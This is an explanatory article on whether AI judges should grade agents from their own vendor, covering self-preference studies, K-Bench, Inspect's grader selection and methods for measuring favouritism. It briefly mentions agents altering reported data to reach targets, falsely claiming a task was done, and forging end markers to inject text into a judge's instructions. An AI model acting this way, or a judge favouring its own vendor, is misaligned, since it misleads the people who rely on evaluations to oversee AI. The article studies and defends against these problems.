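# Cross-vendor judging in agent evaluations: whether an AI judge should grade its own vendor's agents

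## Why a judge from another vendor is used

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Researchers compare agents by setting them tasks and scoring the work, and in many of these evaluations a second language model, called the judge, does the scoring. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated evaluations, often with a language model as grader, as "increasingly central" to how organisations compare AI capabilities.

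A common rule is that the judge must not come from the same vendor as the agent under test, or at least not from the same model family. For example, an OpenAI model would not grade an agent that runs on an OpenAI model. A vendor is the company or group that releases a model, and a model family is a line of models from one developer, usually with shared data and training methods. The rule has three reasons behind it. The judge may favour work that resembles its own, it may miss the same errors that the agent makes, and a vendor that grades its own product has a stake in the result. These concerns are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

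### From task to score

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. It produces two things to grade: a record of what the agent did and wrote, and the resulting state of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

Evaluators do not need a judge when a program can check the outcome. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, gives the agent a reported bug from a public code repository and then runs the repository's tests. The repair passes only if the tests that failed before now succeed and the others still succeed. Anthropic recommends such checks wherever possible and a language model judge where necessary. A judge is often necessary because tasks such as a market survey or an analysis of messy data have no single correct output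 for a program to check against.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) consists entirely of such cases. It takes 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial research agent and gives each one to nine models. In the opening example, a scientist attaches a table of gene activity across samples and asks which genes differ between conditions, and whether an apparent "batch effect" (a difference caused by how the laboratory processed the samples) is real. The agent gets the message and the file in an isolated computing environment with a shell, file tools and web search, and nobody answers follow-up questions. It might load the table, fit a statistical model, and produce a spreadsheet of genes, two figures and a written answer, but there is no answer key to grade them against.

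The judge then receives the original request, the agent's final answer with model and vendor names removed, a summary of every tool call and error, a list of the files the agent produced, and read-only access to those files. The judge can use tools, so it can, for example, open a spreadsheet and look for a number that the answer quotes. Judges in K-Bench opened four files per assessment on average.

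The judge turns this reading into a number by applying a rubric, a set of written criteria. The K-Bench rubric has eight dimensions, including scientific accuracy, data handling, communication and honesty. Each is scored from 0 to 10, with written descriptions at 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10. An 8 means that "a domain scientist would accept this work with minor edits". Some of the scoring takes little judgment. For example, an agent that claims to have analysed a file it never opened gets 0 for data handling, and the judge can check in the digest whether the agent opened the file.

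Other parts of the rubric require the judge to use discretion. For scientific accuracy, work gets an 8 if it is slightly imprecise but its conclusions still hold, and a 5 if it has questionable choices of method or minor errors that a reviewer would flag. If the agent corrected for the batch effect with a method that only some statisticians would accept, the judge has to choose between 8 and 5 using its own understanding of statistics. The judge also gives an overall score, which the instructions define as a holistic verdict and explicitly not an average, and answers yes or no to whether the scientist would be satisfied without any follow-up.

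Brueckner and colleagues had three judges score every run. On average, two judges differed by 0.59 points on communication and 1.47 points on scientific accuracy. Because judges have this much discretion, it matters which vendor a judge comes from.

### Scores, pairs and rubrics

Judges can give verdicts in several forms. In score judging, the judge gives a single piece of work a number. In pairwise judging, it compares two pieces of work on the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Rubric judging breaks the verdict into written criteria and is often combined with scoring, as in K-Bench.

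A stricter kind of rubric judging allows only pass or fail on each criterion. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, works this way. Human annotators give each criterion a weight *w*, the judge marks it *y* = 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the score for the task is the weighted share of passes:

$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, y_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a report that meets the first and third scores 4/6, or 0.67. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the task scores. Narrow criteria leave less to the judge's discretion, but the judge still has to decide whether a loosely worded sentence meets a criterion.

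Single scores vary when a judge repeats the rating. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models each rated the same answers ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer. Pairwise verdicts depend on which answer comes first, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, swapping the order. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of agents. A common shortcut is to compare every agent with one fixed opponent and rank the agents by their results against it, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) sets out formally.

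### Order and level

A judge can rank agents correctly and still score them too high or too low overall. A judge's general tendency to score high or low, whoever did the work, is called judge severity. In K-Bench, three judges ranked the nine models almost identically. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among rankings that equals 1 when they are the same, was 0.955. Yet the judges' average scores were 5.37, 6.24 and 6.38. Two of the judges each scored two models at or above the "acceptable" mark of 8, and the strictest scored none that high.

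Correcting a judge's severity does not improve its rankings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 methods for adjusting judges' scores towards human ones. Fourteen significantly reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with human judgments stayed at 0.494. A judge that ranks models well may also grade individual answers poorly. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), a crude check for matching words ranked models about as well as the best judges did, but its agreement with humans on individual answers was far worse.

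A judge can also get the size of the gap between two systems wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples. Both preferred the same version nearly every time, but the judge's gap between versions was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. With only one rater, the comparison can't show whether the judge or the rater was wrong.

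A judge that is harsh to every agent except its own vendor's can change the ranking, which would stay the same if the judge lowered every score by the same amount. Using a judge whose vendor has no model in the ranking may therefore protect the order of the agents. It does not ensure that the scores are at the right level, because such a judge can be as lenient or as severe as any other.

### Three reasons for the rule

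The first reason to use a judge from another vendor is possible favouritism. Self-judging, where a model grades its own work, is a fault only if it leads to self-preference, which is extra credit beyond what the quality of the work warrants. Family preference is the same extra credit given to other models in the judge's family. Researchers now routinely flag these risks. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) warns that self-preference may affect its results on two of its datasets, because Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 both produced the agent runs and served as one of the judges.

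A high score from a judge made by the agent's own vendor doesn't prove favoritism, since the agent may be the best. Testing for favoritism requires comparing different judges' scores for the same work. Suppose a judge gives its own vendor's agent an 8 and the other agents 5 on average, while outside judges give those same runs 8 and 6. The related judge is stricter overall, but it puts the agent 3 points ahead, while the outside judges put it only 2 ahead. Subtracting one lead from the other leaves a 1-point difference. Brueckner and colleagues use this method for contestant judges, meaning judges that are also among the models being ranked. It removes differences in overall strictness and any quality that all the judges can see. Ruling out that the related judge noticed a real merit the others missed requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judges.

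A judge can also inflate the scores of its own vendor's models without favouring them, because it may share their blind spots. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes how a GPT-based judge may give high marks to clinical text with errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognise. The judge would miss the same error in any model's work, but related models make it more often and so benefit more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern on questions with known answers. Judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves, which inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from its own provider or family.

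Detecting a judge's blind spot requires reference labels, which are verdicts from outside the judge, such as test results or experts' decisions. The main check is whether the judge's false acceptances, where it passes work that the reference label marks as failed, cluster on its own family's work. Agreement among judges cannot reveal a shared blind spot, because judges that make the same error agree about it. Hiding the agent's name might well reduce favouritism, but it does not reveal blind spots either. A judge from another vendor helps only to the extent that its mistakes are different, and they may not be, since models from different vendors can share ancestry. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

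The conflict of interest concerns people and companies, and it would exist even if every judge were perfectly fair. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in published papers. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the benchmark, including a checker that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%.

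The faults were real and the repairs sound reasonable. But a vendor has more reason to look for grading faults when its own model does badly than when a rival's does, and repairs found that way help one model unless somebody reruns the rest. None of this depended on which vendor made the judge. A company that uses an outside judge can still choose the tasks, write the rubric, and pick the most lenient of several outside judges. Readers therefore need to know who chose the judge and the rubric, whether they did so before seeing results, whether corrections applied to every agent, and whether someone with no stake gets the same scores.

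### Where the worry came from

The concern about favouritism dates from the first systematic work on language models as judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. They compared the verdicts of model judges with about 3,000 votes from 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. The main result was that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, more than the 81% on which the humans agreed with one another.

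Zheng and colleagues examined several possible flaws in AI judges, including "self-enhancement bias", a term they took from social psychology. They compared how often each model won under each judge with how often it won under human labellers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the other two judges also favoured some models besides themselves. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not determine whether the bias existed, because they had little data and the differences were small. They added that a controlled test would be hard because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Later papers often omit this caution. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists self-enhancement among the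 biases that this early work reported.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles with human-written summaries from each of two datasets and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise the same articles. Each model was then given pairs of summaries, one its own and one from another source. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to pick the one it had written. The order of the summaries affected the models' choices (Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the order was swapped), so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

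GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90%. Across the differently trained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The relation was nearly linear, and versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or judging length, fell on the same line. When the researchers swapped the authorship labels on one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary carried their own name.

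This is decent evidence that a model's recognition of its own summaries increases its preference for them, though Panickssery and colleagues don't claim to have proven causation. It is weaker evidence of unfairness, because they did not control for the quality of the summaries, and a model that writes better summaries ought to prefer them. Their indirect answer to that objection is that when two models judged the same pairs, their rates of preferring their own work added up to more than 100%, so on some articles each preferred its own summary, and they cannot both have been right. How much of such self-preference is real remains in dispute. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings stayed statistically significant after allowing for judges' ordinary unreliability on hard questions.

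## What benchmarks, evaluation software and official guidance require

Evaluators have no common standard for choosing a judge. Some benchmark designers let a model grade its own work, some forbid only self-grading, and others exclude every model from the agent's vendor. The UK government's evaluation software lets a model grade itself unless the evaluator picks another judge, and the main international guidance does not forbid self-grading. Several agent benchmarks published in 2026 let the models being tested act as judges and then check how much difference that made.

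### Benchmarks where contestants judge

*TraderBench* (2026), a test of financial trading agents, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as its baseline judge, even for answers from an agent that runs on GPT-5.2. *EvoWeb* (2026) tests coding agents on a series of requests to change web applications. Its default judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also one of the agents under test. *APEX-Agents* (2026) runs eight agents eight times each on 480 tasks and uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash as both the judge and one of the agents.

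*APEX-Agents* names self-preference as a risk of its own set-up and compares the judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts on 747 rubric criteria. *EvoWeb* has judges from three other vendors grade the same runs again, and *TraderBench* tries two other judges on GPT-5.2's answers. Checks like these show readers how large the problem is in each benchmark, which a ban on same-vendor judges would not. But the designers have already chosen the judge when they run the check, and they still have to decide what to do if it finds a bias.

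Researchers sometimes use self-judging because it is easy. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of conversations with models that can read images, had each model grade its own conversations in the main runs, which the paper calls both convenient and a conflict of interest. All eleven models then graded every conversation. The paper reports their consensus for open models but the self-graded results for closed models. Readers can't safely compare an open model with a closed one, because different judges scored them.

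Other designers separate the agent's work from its grading but still let a judge grade agents from its own vendor. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), agents build computer simulations of living tissue from published studies. When an agent finishes, a program reruns its final simulation without the agent. A scoring agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then checks the result against three to ten pass-or-fail criteria that the agent under test never sees. The scoring agent works in a read-only workspace with no network access. The agent under test also rates its own attempts from 0 to 8 to guide its revisions, but those ratings do not count towards the score.

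These barriers stop an agent from tailoring its work to the criteria or giving the judge doctored output. They would work just as well if the agent and the judge ran on the same model, so they do not address mistakes the two share.

### Bans on self-judging and on same-vendor judges

The mildest restriction only bars a model from judging itself. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a target, for example by altering the data they are supposed to report on. Four models score the severity of the misconduct, and all four are also tested as agents. The median of their scores decides whether a run counts as safe or misaligned. When the agent runs on one of these models, the researchers leave that model out of the judging.

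If the agent's own model rates a run's severity at 1 and the other judges rate it at 2, 4 and 5, the median of the four scores is 3. This does not exceed the benchmark's threshold of 3, so the run counts as safe. Without the agent's own model, the median is 4 and the run counts as misaligned. The researchers compared verdicts with and without the agent's own model on 318 runs, and every verdict that changed was safe with it and misaligned without it.

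A ban on self-judging may be too narrow, because it still allows a vendor's other models to judge. In K-Bench, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol ranked another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. Brueckner and colleagues could not tell whether gpt-5.6-sol recognised a related model or just differed from the other judges on quality.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), which evaluates a system of agents that maintains software documentation, has a stricter rule. Its three judges come from three model families, "none of them the family of the agent's generation model". The researchers count models from the same developer as one family, so the rule in effect bars the agent's vendor from the panel. A fourth judge, from the same developer as the agent's model, grades the same items as a probe. The researchers report how its verdicts differ from the panel's but exclude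 them from all headline results.

The ban in *Mind the Gap* is based on who developed the underlying model. A company that sells an agent built on another developer's model might have its own stake in the result, which the ban would not address. Readers also cannot verify that the researchers followed the rule, because the paper replaces all model names with letters.

The rule was also fairly easy to follow in this case, since one model generates the agent's work and three judges from other vendors can grade all of it. It is harder to follow when agents from many vendors compete. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a way to test models for particular applications, recommends a judge from a different family "whenever the comparison is between vendors". The paper acknowledges that its own chatbot test breaks this rule, because the judge belongs to the same family as one of the models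 being compared.

### Outside judges and mixed panels

Using an outside judge for every agent would satisfy all of these rules. Brueckner and colleagues come close to recommending this. Two of their three judges also compete in K-Bench. Where the combined ranking disagrees with the ranking from the third judge, which does not compete, they write that "the neutral one is preferable". They still publish the combined ranking, although its order at the top depends on a single judge.

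A benchmark that ranks models from all the leading vendors leaves few strong models to serve as outside judges. This may be why designers more often use a panel of judges from several vendors and also test some or all of those judges. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents act safely in risky situations, uses GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges and also tests all three. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behaviour from records of real use, has three judges, and two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, are among the nine models it ranks.

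On such a panel, a biased judge determines only part of the score. If the panel averages three judges' scores and one judge gives its own vendor's agent an extra point, the agent gains a third of a point. On a panel of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, each of those vendors' agents has a related judge, which agents from smaller vendors lack. If all three judges favoured their own vendors equally, the order among the three big vendors would stay the same, but other vendors' agents would score slightly lower relative to theirs.

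*AURA-Eval* tested for bias by replacing the related judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of each affected model's runs. Its main results still used the original panel.

### What happens when nobody chooses a judge

Evaluators who have no rule of their own may simply accept whatever their software does. Inspect is a software framework for running evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its documentation page on judges, UK AISI's *Model Grading*, describes how the built-in scorer picks one:

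1. If the evaluator names a model in the scorer's code, Inspect uses that model.
2. If not, Inspect looks for a model that the evaluator has assigned to a role, which by default has the name "grader". The evaluator can make this assignment when starting the evaluation, without editing the benchmark's code.
3. If there is no such model either, the model under test grades its own answers.

An evaluator might compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but forget to choose a judge, so that each model grades its own answers. The evaluation would still run normally and produce three scores, but each model could have favoured itself, and each set of answers would have had a different judge. A model could come first just because it grades leniently, even if it would have been equally lenient with its rivals.

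The evaluator can prevent this with the setting `ModelRole("grader", required=True)`, which makes Inspect stop with an error if nobody has assigned a grader. The setting does not compare the grader with the model under test, so an evaluator can still choose the same model, or another from the same vendor, as the grader.

Naming a judge in the benchmark's code makes scores easier to compare because everyone uses the same judge. But if someone later tests the judge model itself, or a newer model from the same vendor, the result is self-judging or same-vendor judging that nobody chose.

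Inspect also supports panels. The evaluator lists several models, and a grade counts only if more than half of them give it. If one of three judges returns something that Inspect cannot read as a grade, the other two must still agree, or the answer gets no score. UK AISI's example panel has models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, though Inspect doesn't require evaluators to mix vendors. Inspect saves each judge's vote, so anyone with the log can later look at the verdicts without the judge from the agent's vendor.

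### Official guidance

The main official text is the *Best Practice* document on automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the document's completion on 23 July 2026. The document is mainly for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. Agent evaluations are formally outside its scope, but the Network says the practices apply to many of them.

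The document neither bans self-judging nor advises which vendor a judge should come from. Its firmest requirement is that evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for all the models they compare. They should also validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and check it for bias and calibration. The Network suggests using multiple judges or rubrics as an option.

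The Network also suggests prediction-powered inference, a technique that uses a small set of human verdicts to correct a large set of automated ones. Suppose a judge passes 60% of an agent's 1,000 runs. Experts grade 100 of those runs and pass 50%, while the judge passed 58% of the same 100. The judge's pass rate was 8 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the runs is 52%. In a comparison between vendors, the evaluator would have to calculate a separate correction for each agent, because a single correction for all of them would remove the judge's average error but leave any favouritism in place.

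Requiring the same graders for every agent can conflict with banning same-vendor judges. For example, two equally good agents might be graded by a panel as uneven as K-Bench's, whose judges gave average scores of 5.37, 6.24 and 6.38. If the evaluator removes the judge from each agent's own vendor, an agent from the strictest judge's vendor averages 6.31, while one from the most lenient judge's vendor averages 5.81. The ban creates this half-point gap even though no judge favoured either agent.

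Changing which judges are used can change a model's score. When *TraceDance* left out the GPT judge, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 32.4% to 42.1%. The benchmark for outcome-driven violations has the same problem in principle, because a model that also serves as a judge gets three verdicts per run, while other models get four.

A judge from a vendor with no agents in the evaluation can grade every agent without a conflict of interest. Evaluators who cannot find a suitable one could adjust for how harshly each judge scores before removing any scores. They could also publish the whole ranking several times, leaving out a different judge each time, so that the same judges grade every agent within each version.

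The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers both language models and agent systems, and adoption is voluntary. The Network used it as a guide for its design principles of comparability, external validity and cost control. The requirement to use the same graders falls under comparability. The Network's July document still lists NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft.

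Google, a model vendor, has also outlined a three-part method for auditing AI judges, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. In its guidance, Google warns that a judge may give higher scores to responses from related models.

### The case for using the same model

Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer who advises companies on evaluation, writes in *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (hamel.dev, 2025) that using the same model is "usually fine". He argues that judging is a different task from producing the work, and that what ultimately matters is the judge's agreement with people, which a developer can measure directly.

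The recommended method is to give the judge a narrow yes-or-no question and refine its instructions until its answers match human labels. The developer then tests it on labelled examples not used in the refining, measuring the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If the judge can't reach high rates on both, the developer should try another model. The advice doesn't start with another vendor's model, because adding a provider can take real effort in some organisations.

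This advice is sensible for a team that builds one product and wants to know whether it works. Measured agreement with people is also better evidence of a judge's quality than the name of its vendor. An untested judge from another vendor could easily be worse than one from the agent's own vendor that agrees well with human labels.

The advice is less safe for a ranking of several vendors' agents, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. If an agent truly succeeds on a share *p* of its runs, the share that the judge passes is

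$$\text{measured pass rate} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)(1-\text{TNR})$$

Suppose two agents each succeed on half their runs, and a judge passes 95% of the good work from both. The judge correctly fails 90% of the bad work from a rival vendor's agent, but only 80% of the bad work from its own vendor's agent. The rival agent's measured pass rate is then 0.475 + 0.05, or 52.5%, while the related agent's is 0.475 + 0.10, or 57.5%, a five-point gap even though both succeed equally often. A developer who pooled the labels from both agents would see a true negative rate of 85% and might reasonably be satisfied with it.

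So Husain and those who want a judge from another vendor disagree less than they seem to. *Beyond Leaderboards* recommends a judge from a different model family only for comparisons between vendors, and Husain's test would work for those comparisons too if the evaluator measured both rates separately for each vendor's agents. That takes much more human labelling, so using a judge from another vendor is the easier precaution.

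### Cost and repeatability

Even so, extra judges are expensive. In a file-format conversion test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the conversions. *APEX-Agents* gives a separate grade for each of about four criteria per task, so its 30,720 runs require roughly 125,000 grades, and each additional judge would add another 125,000. Testing a single agent on *EvoWeb* takes about 1,600 browser sessions, each with several steps.

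Judges that can use tools are especially expensive, which can narrow the choice of vendors. *AJ-Bench* (2026) measures how well models judge agents' work, with and without tools to inspect the agent's environment. It tested 13 models from nine vendors without tools but, for budget reasons, only GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with them. An evaluator limited to those two tool-using judges who wanted to rank agents from both OpenAI and DeepSeek would have no judge from a third vendor.

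A judge's verdicts can also be hard to reproduce. Evaluators often set the judge's temperature to zero to make its output less random, as *Mind the Gap* did. This helps, but in one test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a judge at temperature zero still changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items. Some variation comes from the provider, for example from how its servers group requests.

Inspect marks the beginning and end of the agent's answer with a new random code in each grading request, so that an agent cannot write a fake end marker and follow it with text that looks like part of the judge's instructions. UK AISI warns that regrading an old log may not reproduce the original grades exactly, because the code changes every time. The Network asks evaluators to keep the judge's logs as well as the agent's, along with the model version, the provider and the scoring settings.

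## Experiments on open-ended answers: separating favouritism from quality

Extra judges cost money, so evaluators need to know how much a judge favours its own family. Most experiments on this use single written answers instead of agents' runs, because answers are cheap to produce and every judge can grade all of them. The questions are often open-ended, so no answer key can show whether a judge gives its family's answers high scores because it favours them or because they are good.

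### What a score is made of

Awuni and colleagues separate these possibilities by splitting a score into four parts. Suppose several judges all score the same candidates, meaning the models that wrote the answers. The average score that judge *j* gives candidate *c* is

$$S_{jc} = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, $a_j$ is the judge's severity relative to that average, and $b_c$ is the candidate's quality as rated by all the judges together. The remainder, $\gamma_{jc}$, is the interaction between this judge and this candidate.

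Favouritism can appear only in the interaction between judge and candidate, because a judge with a favourite scores that candidate higher than the judge's leniency and the candidate's quality together predict. The extra score can also reflect a real merit that only this judge noticed.

The obvious test is to take one judge and compare its score for its own family, *f*, with its score for another candidate, *c*:

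$$S_{ff} - S_{fc} = (b_f - b_c) + (\gamma_{ff} - \gamma_{fc})$$

This test cancels out the judge's severity but not the difference in quality. It will therefore make a fair judge from a strong family look biased, and it may miss bias in a judge from a weak family.

Researchers can instead hold the candidate fixed and compare its own family's judge with another judge, *j*:

$$S_{ff} - S_{jf} = (a_f - a_j) + (\gamma_{ff} - \gamma_{jf})$$

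Quality now cancels, because both judges scored the same answers. Severity remains, so a judge that is lenient to everyone will seem to favour its own family. Subtracting one comparison from another removes both problems. This is called a difference-in-differences:

$$D = (S_{ff} - S_{fc}) - (S_{jf} - S_{jc}) = \gamma_{ff} - \gamma_{fc} - \gamma_{jf} + \gamma_{jc}$$

*D* is the difference between two judges' leads, which Brueckner and colleagues calculate in K-Bench. With more judges and candidates, researchers average over them.

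Real scores show why a judge's severity matters. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged an agent that explains how parts of a neural network work, run on four different models in turn. The GPT judge rated the quality of the descriptions lower than the Gemini judge did for both families' versions: 0.48 against 0.58 for the GPT version, and 0.60 against 0.67 for the Gemini version. Its lower score for the GPT version is therefore not enough to show that it is hard on its own family. The difference-in-differences is (0.48 − 0.60) − (0.58 − 0.67), or −0.03, which is close to zero. On a second measure, task accuracy, the same calculation gives +0.11. The paper reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family, and the ranking on task accuracy was the same under both judges.

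The formula assumes that judges differ only in how high they score, but they may also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Suppose two fair judges agree that candidate A is better than candidate B. Judge A uses most of the scale and scores them 9 and 5, while judge B scores them 8 and 6. The formula yields 4 − 2 = 2, although neither judge has a favourite. Researchers can avoid this error by using ranks instead of scores, by rescaling each judge's scores to the same spread, or by estimating how strongly each judge responds to quality.

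### Why two judges are not enough

Even a correct calculation may not show which judge is biased. Take two judges that score each other's answers as well as their own:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 |
| Judge B | 7 | 7 |

The formula gives (8 − 6) − (7 − 7) = 2 for judge A and (7 − 7) − (6 − 8) = 2 for judge B. With two judges and two candidates, both judges always get the same result, because the formula measures only how much they disagree.

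Several explanations fit these scores. The two candidates may be equally good, in which case judge A favours its own candidate by two points. Candidate A may really be two points better, in which case judge B overrates its own candidate. Or candidate A may be one point better, and each judge may favour its own candidate by one point.

A third judge from neither family can help. If it gives both candidates 7, judge A is the outlier, and if it gives them 8 and 6, judge B is. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where this changed the conclusion. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B judged each other's answers and their own on a set of user instructions. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time, so Qwen seemed to favour itself slightly. But a panel of three models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek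 preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By that standard, Qwen underrated its own answers and Llama overrated its own.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, uses a third judge as a control in its test for family preference. The main control judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, is from a different family than either of the two models under test. The test flags a judge only if its result differs from the control's in the expected direction and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

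Without such a control, a single figure for family preference is hard to interpret. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports a same-family preference of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale in scores for customer-service agents. All four judges come from Anthropic or OpenAI. Their scores alone can't show how much of the 0.75 comes from Anthropic's judges overrating Claude agents and how much comes from OpenAI's judges underrating them.

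Even with a third judge, the judges can agree on a wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues compared their panel with human annotators on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The larger model won 66% of the time according to the panel and 63% according to the humans, but the panel and the humans agreed on only 74% of individual pairs.

### Four families of open models

*Who Judges Matters* applies this reasoning to Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5, four model families that anyone can download. Awuni and colleagues used 194 prompts from three public collections. For each prompt they formed all six pairs of families, and a judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements in total. No judge saw its own text, so the experiment measures family preference rather than self-preference.

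In each comparison, the winner gets one unit of support and the loser gets none. Each answer gets half if the judge declares a tie or picks a different winner when the order of the answers changes. Every judge therefore gives out the same total, so a judge's severity doesn't affect the result. The researchers can then remove the effect of quality by comparing how much support different judges give the same candidate.

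They show what happens otherwise. With four families, the interactions in each row and column of the table of results add up to zero, so the obvious test (one judge, its own family against the others) measures

$$\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

while the corrected test (one candidate, its own family's judge against the others) measures

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

The quality term, $b_f$, dominated the obvious test. Its results had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers, which the researchers estimated from the panel's wins and losses. In other words, it mostly measured which family wrote the best answers. This table gives the average support in percent, and the corrected lift in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures:

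| Family | Own judge, own family's answers | Own judge, other families' answers | Other judges, this family's answers | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 48.6 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 50.1 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

After accounting for answer quality, the Yi and Qwen judges favoured their own families by the same amount, although a simple comparison of support rates makes the Yi judge look unbiased and the Qwen judge heavily biased. The Yi judge supported Yi's answers about as often as other families' answers, but Yi's were the weakest of the four, and the other judges supported them only 42.1% of the time. The Qwen judge showed a gap of 16 points in favour of Qwen's answers, but much of that gap reflects their quality. Across all four families, favouritism averaged 6.7 points (95% confidence interval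 5.3 to 8.4).

Holding the candidate fixed rules out its average quality as an explanation, but a related judge might still be better at spotting when a particular answer from its family is good. Awuni and colleagues tested this with human labels. Three researchers trained in language technology compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The team dropped one labeller under rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. If the related judges had been recognising real merit, adjusting for the human verdict should have shrunk the family effect, but it barely changed, going from 0.370 to 0.382 on the scale of the statistical model.

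This is useful evidence because the humans were independent of the panel, but it isn't conclusive. The two labellers agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, and an adjustment based on noisy labels can miss small differences in quality. The judges also weren't very accurate. They matched the humans' agreed verdict 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

The order of the answers also strongly affected the judges. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall and in 78.8% for Gemma. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict half the time, so a rate well above half means the judge is following position. Each reversed pair counts as a tie, which may hide some family preference. Among pairs where the judge chose the same winner both times, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as a better estimate,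 because selecting consistent verdicts changes the mix of judges and questions. For example, Qwen contributes many more such pairs than Gemma.

The size of the lift also depends on other choices. The researchers repeated the analysis in 72 ways, using different prompts, smaller judges or other rules for ties, for example. The lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge cut the main result from 6.7 to 3.7 points. The lift therefore seems reliably positive for these models, but its size varies too much to correct scores on other benchmarks by subtracting 6.7 points.

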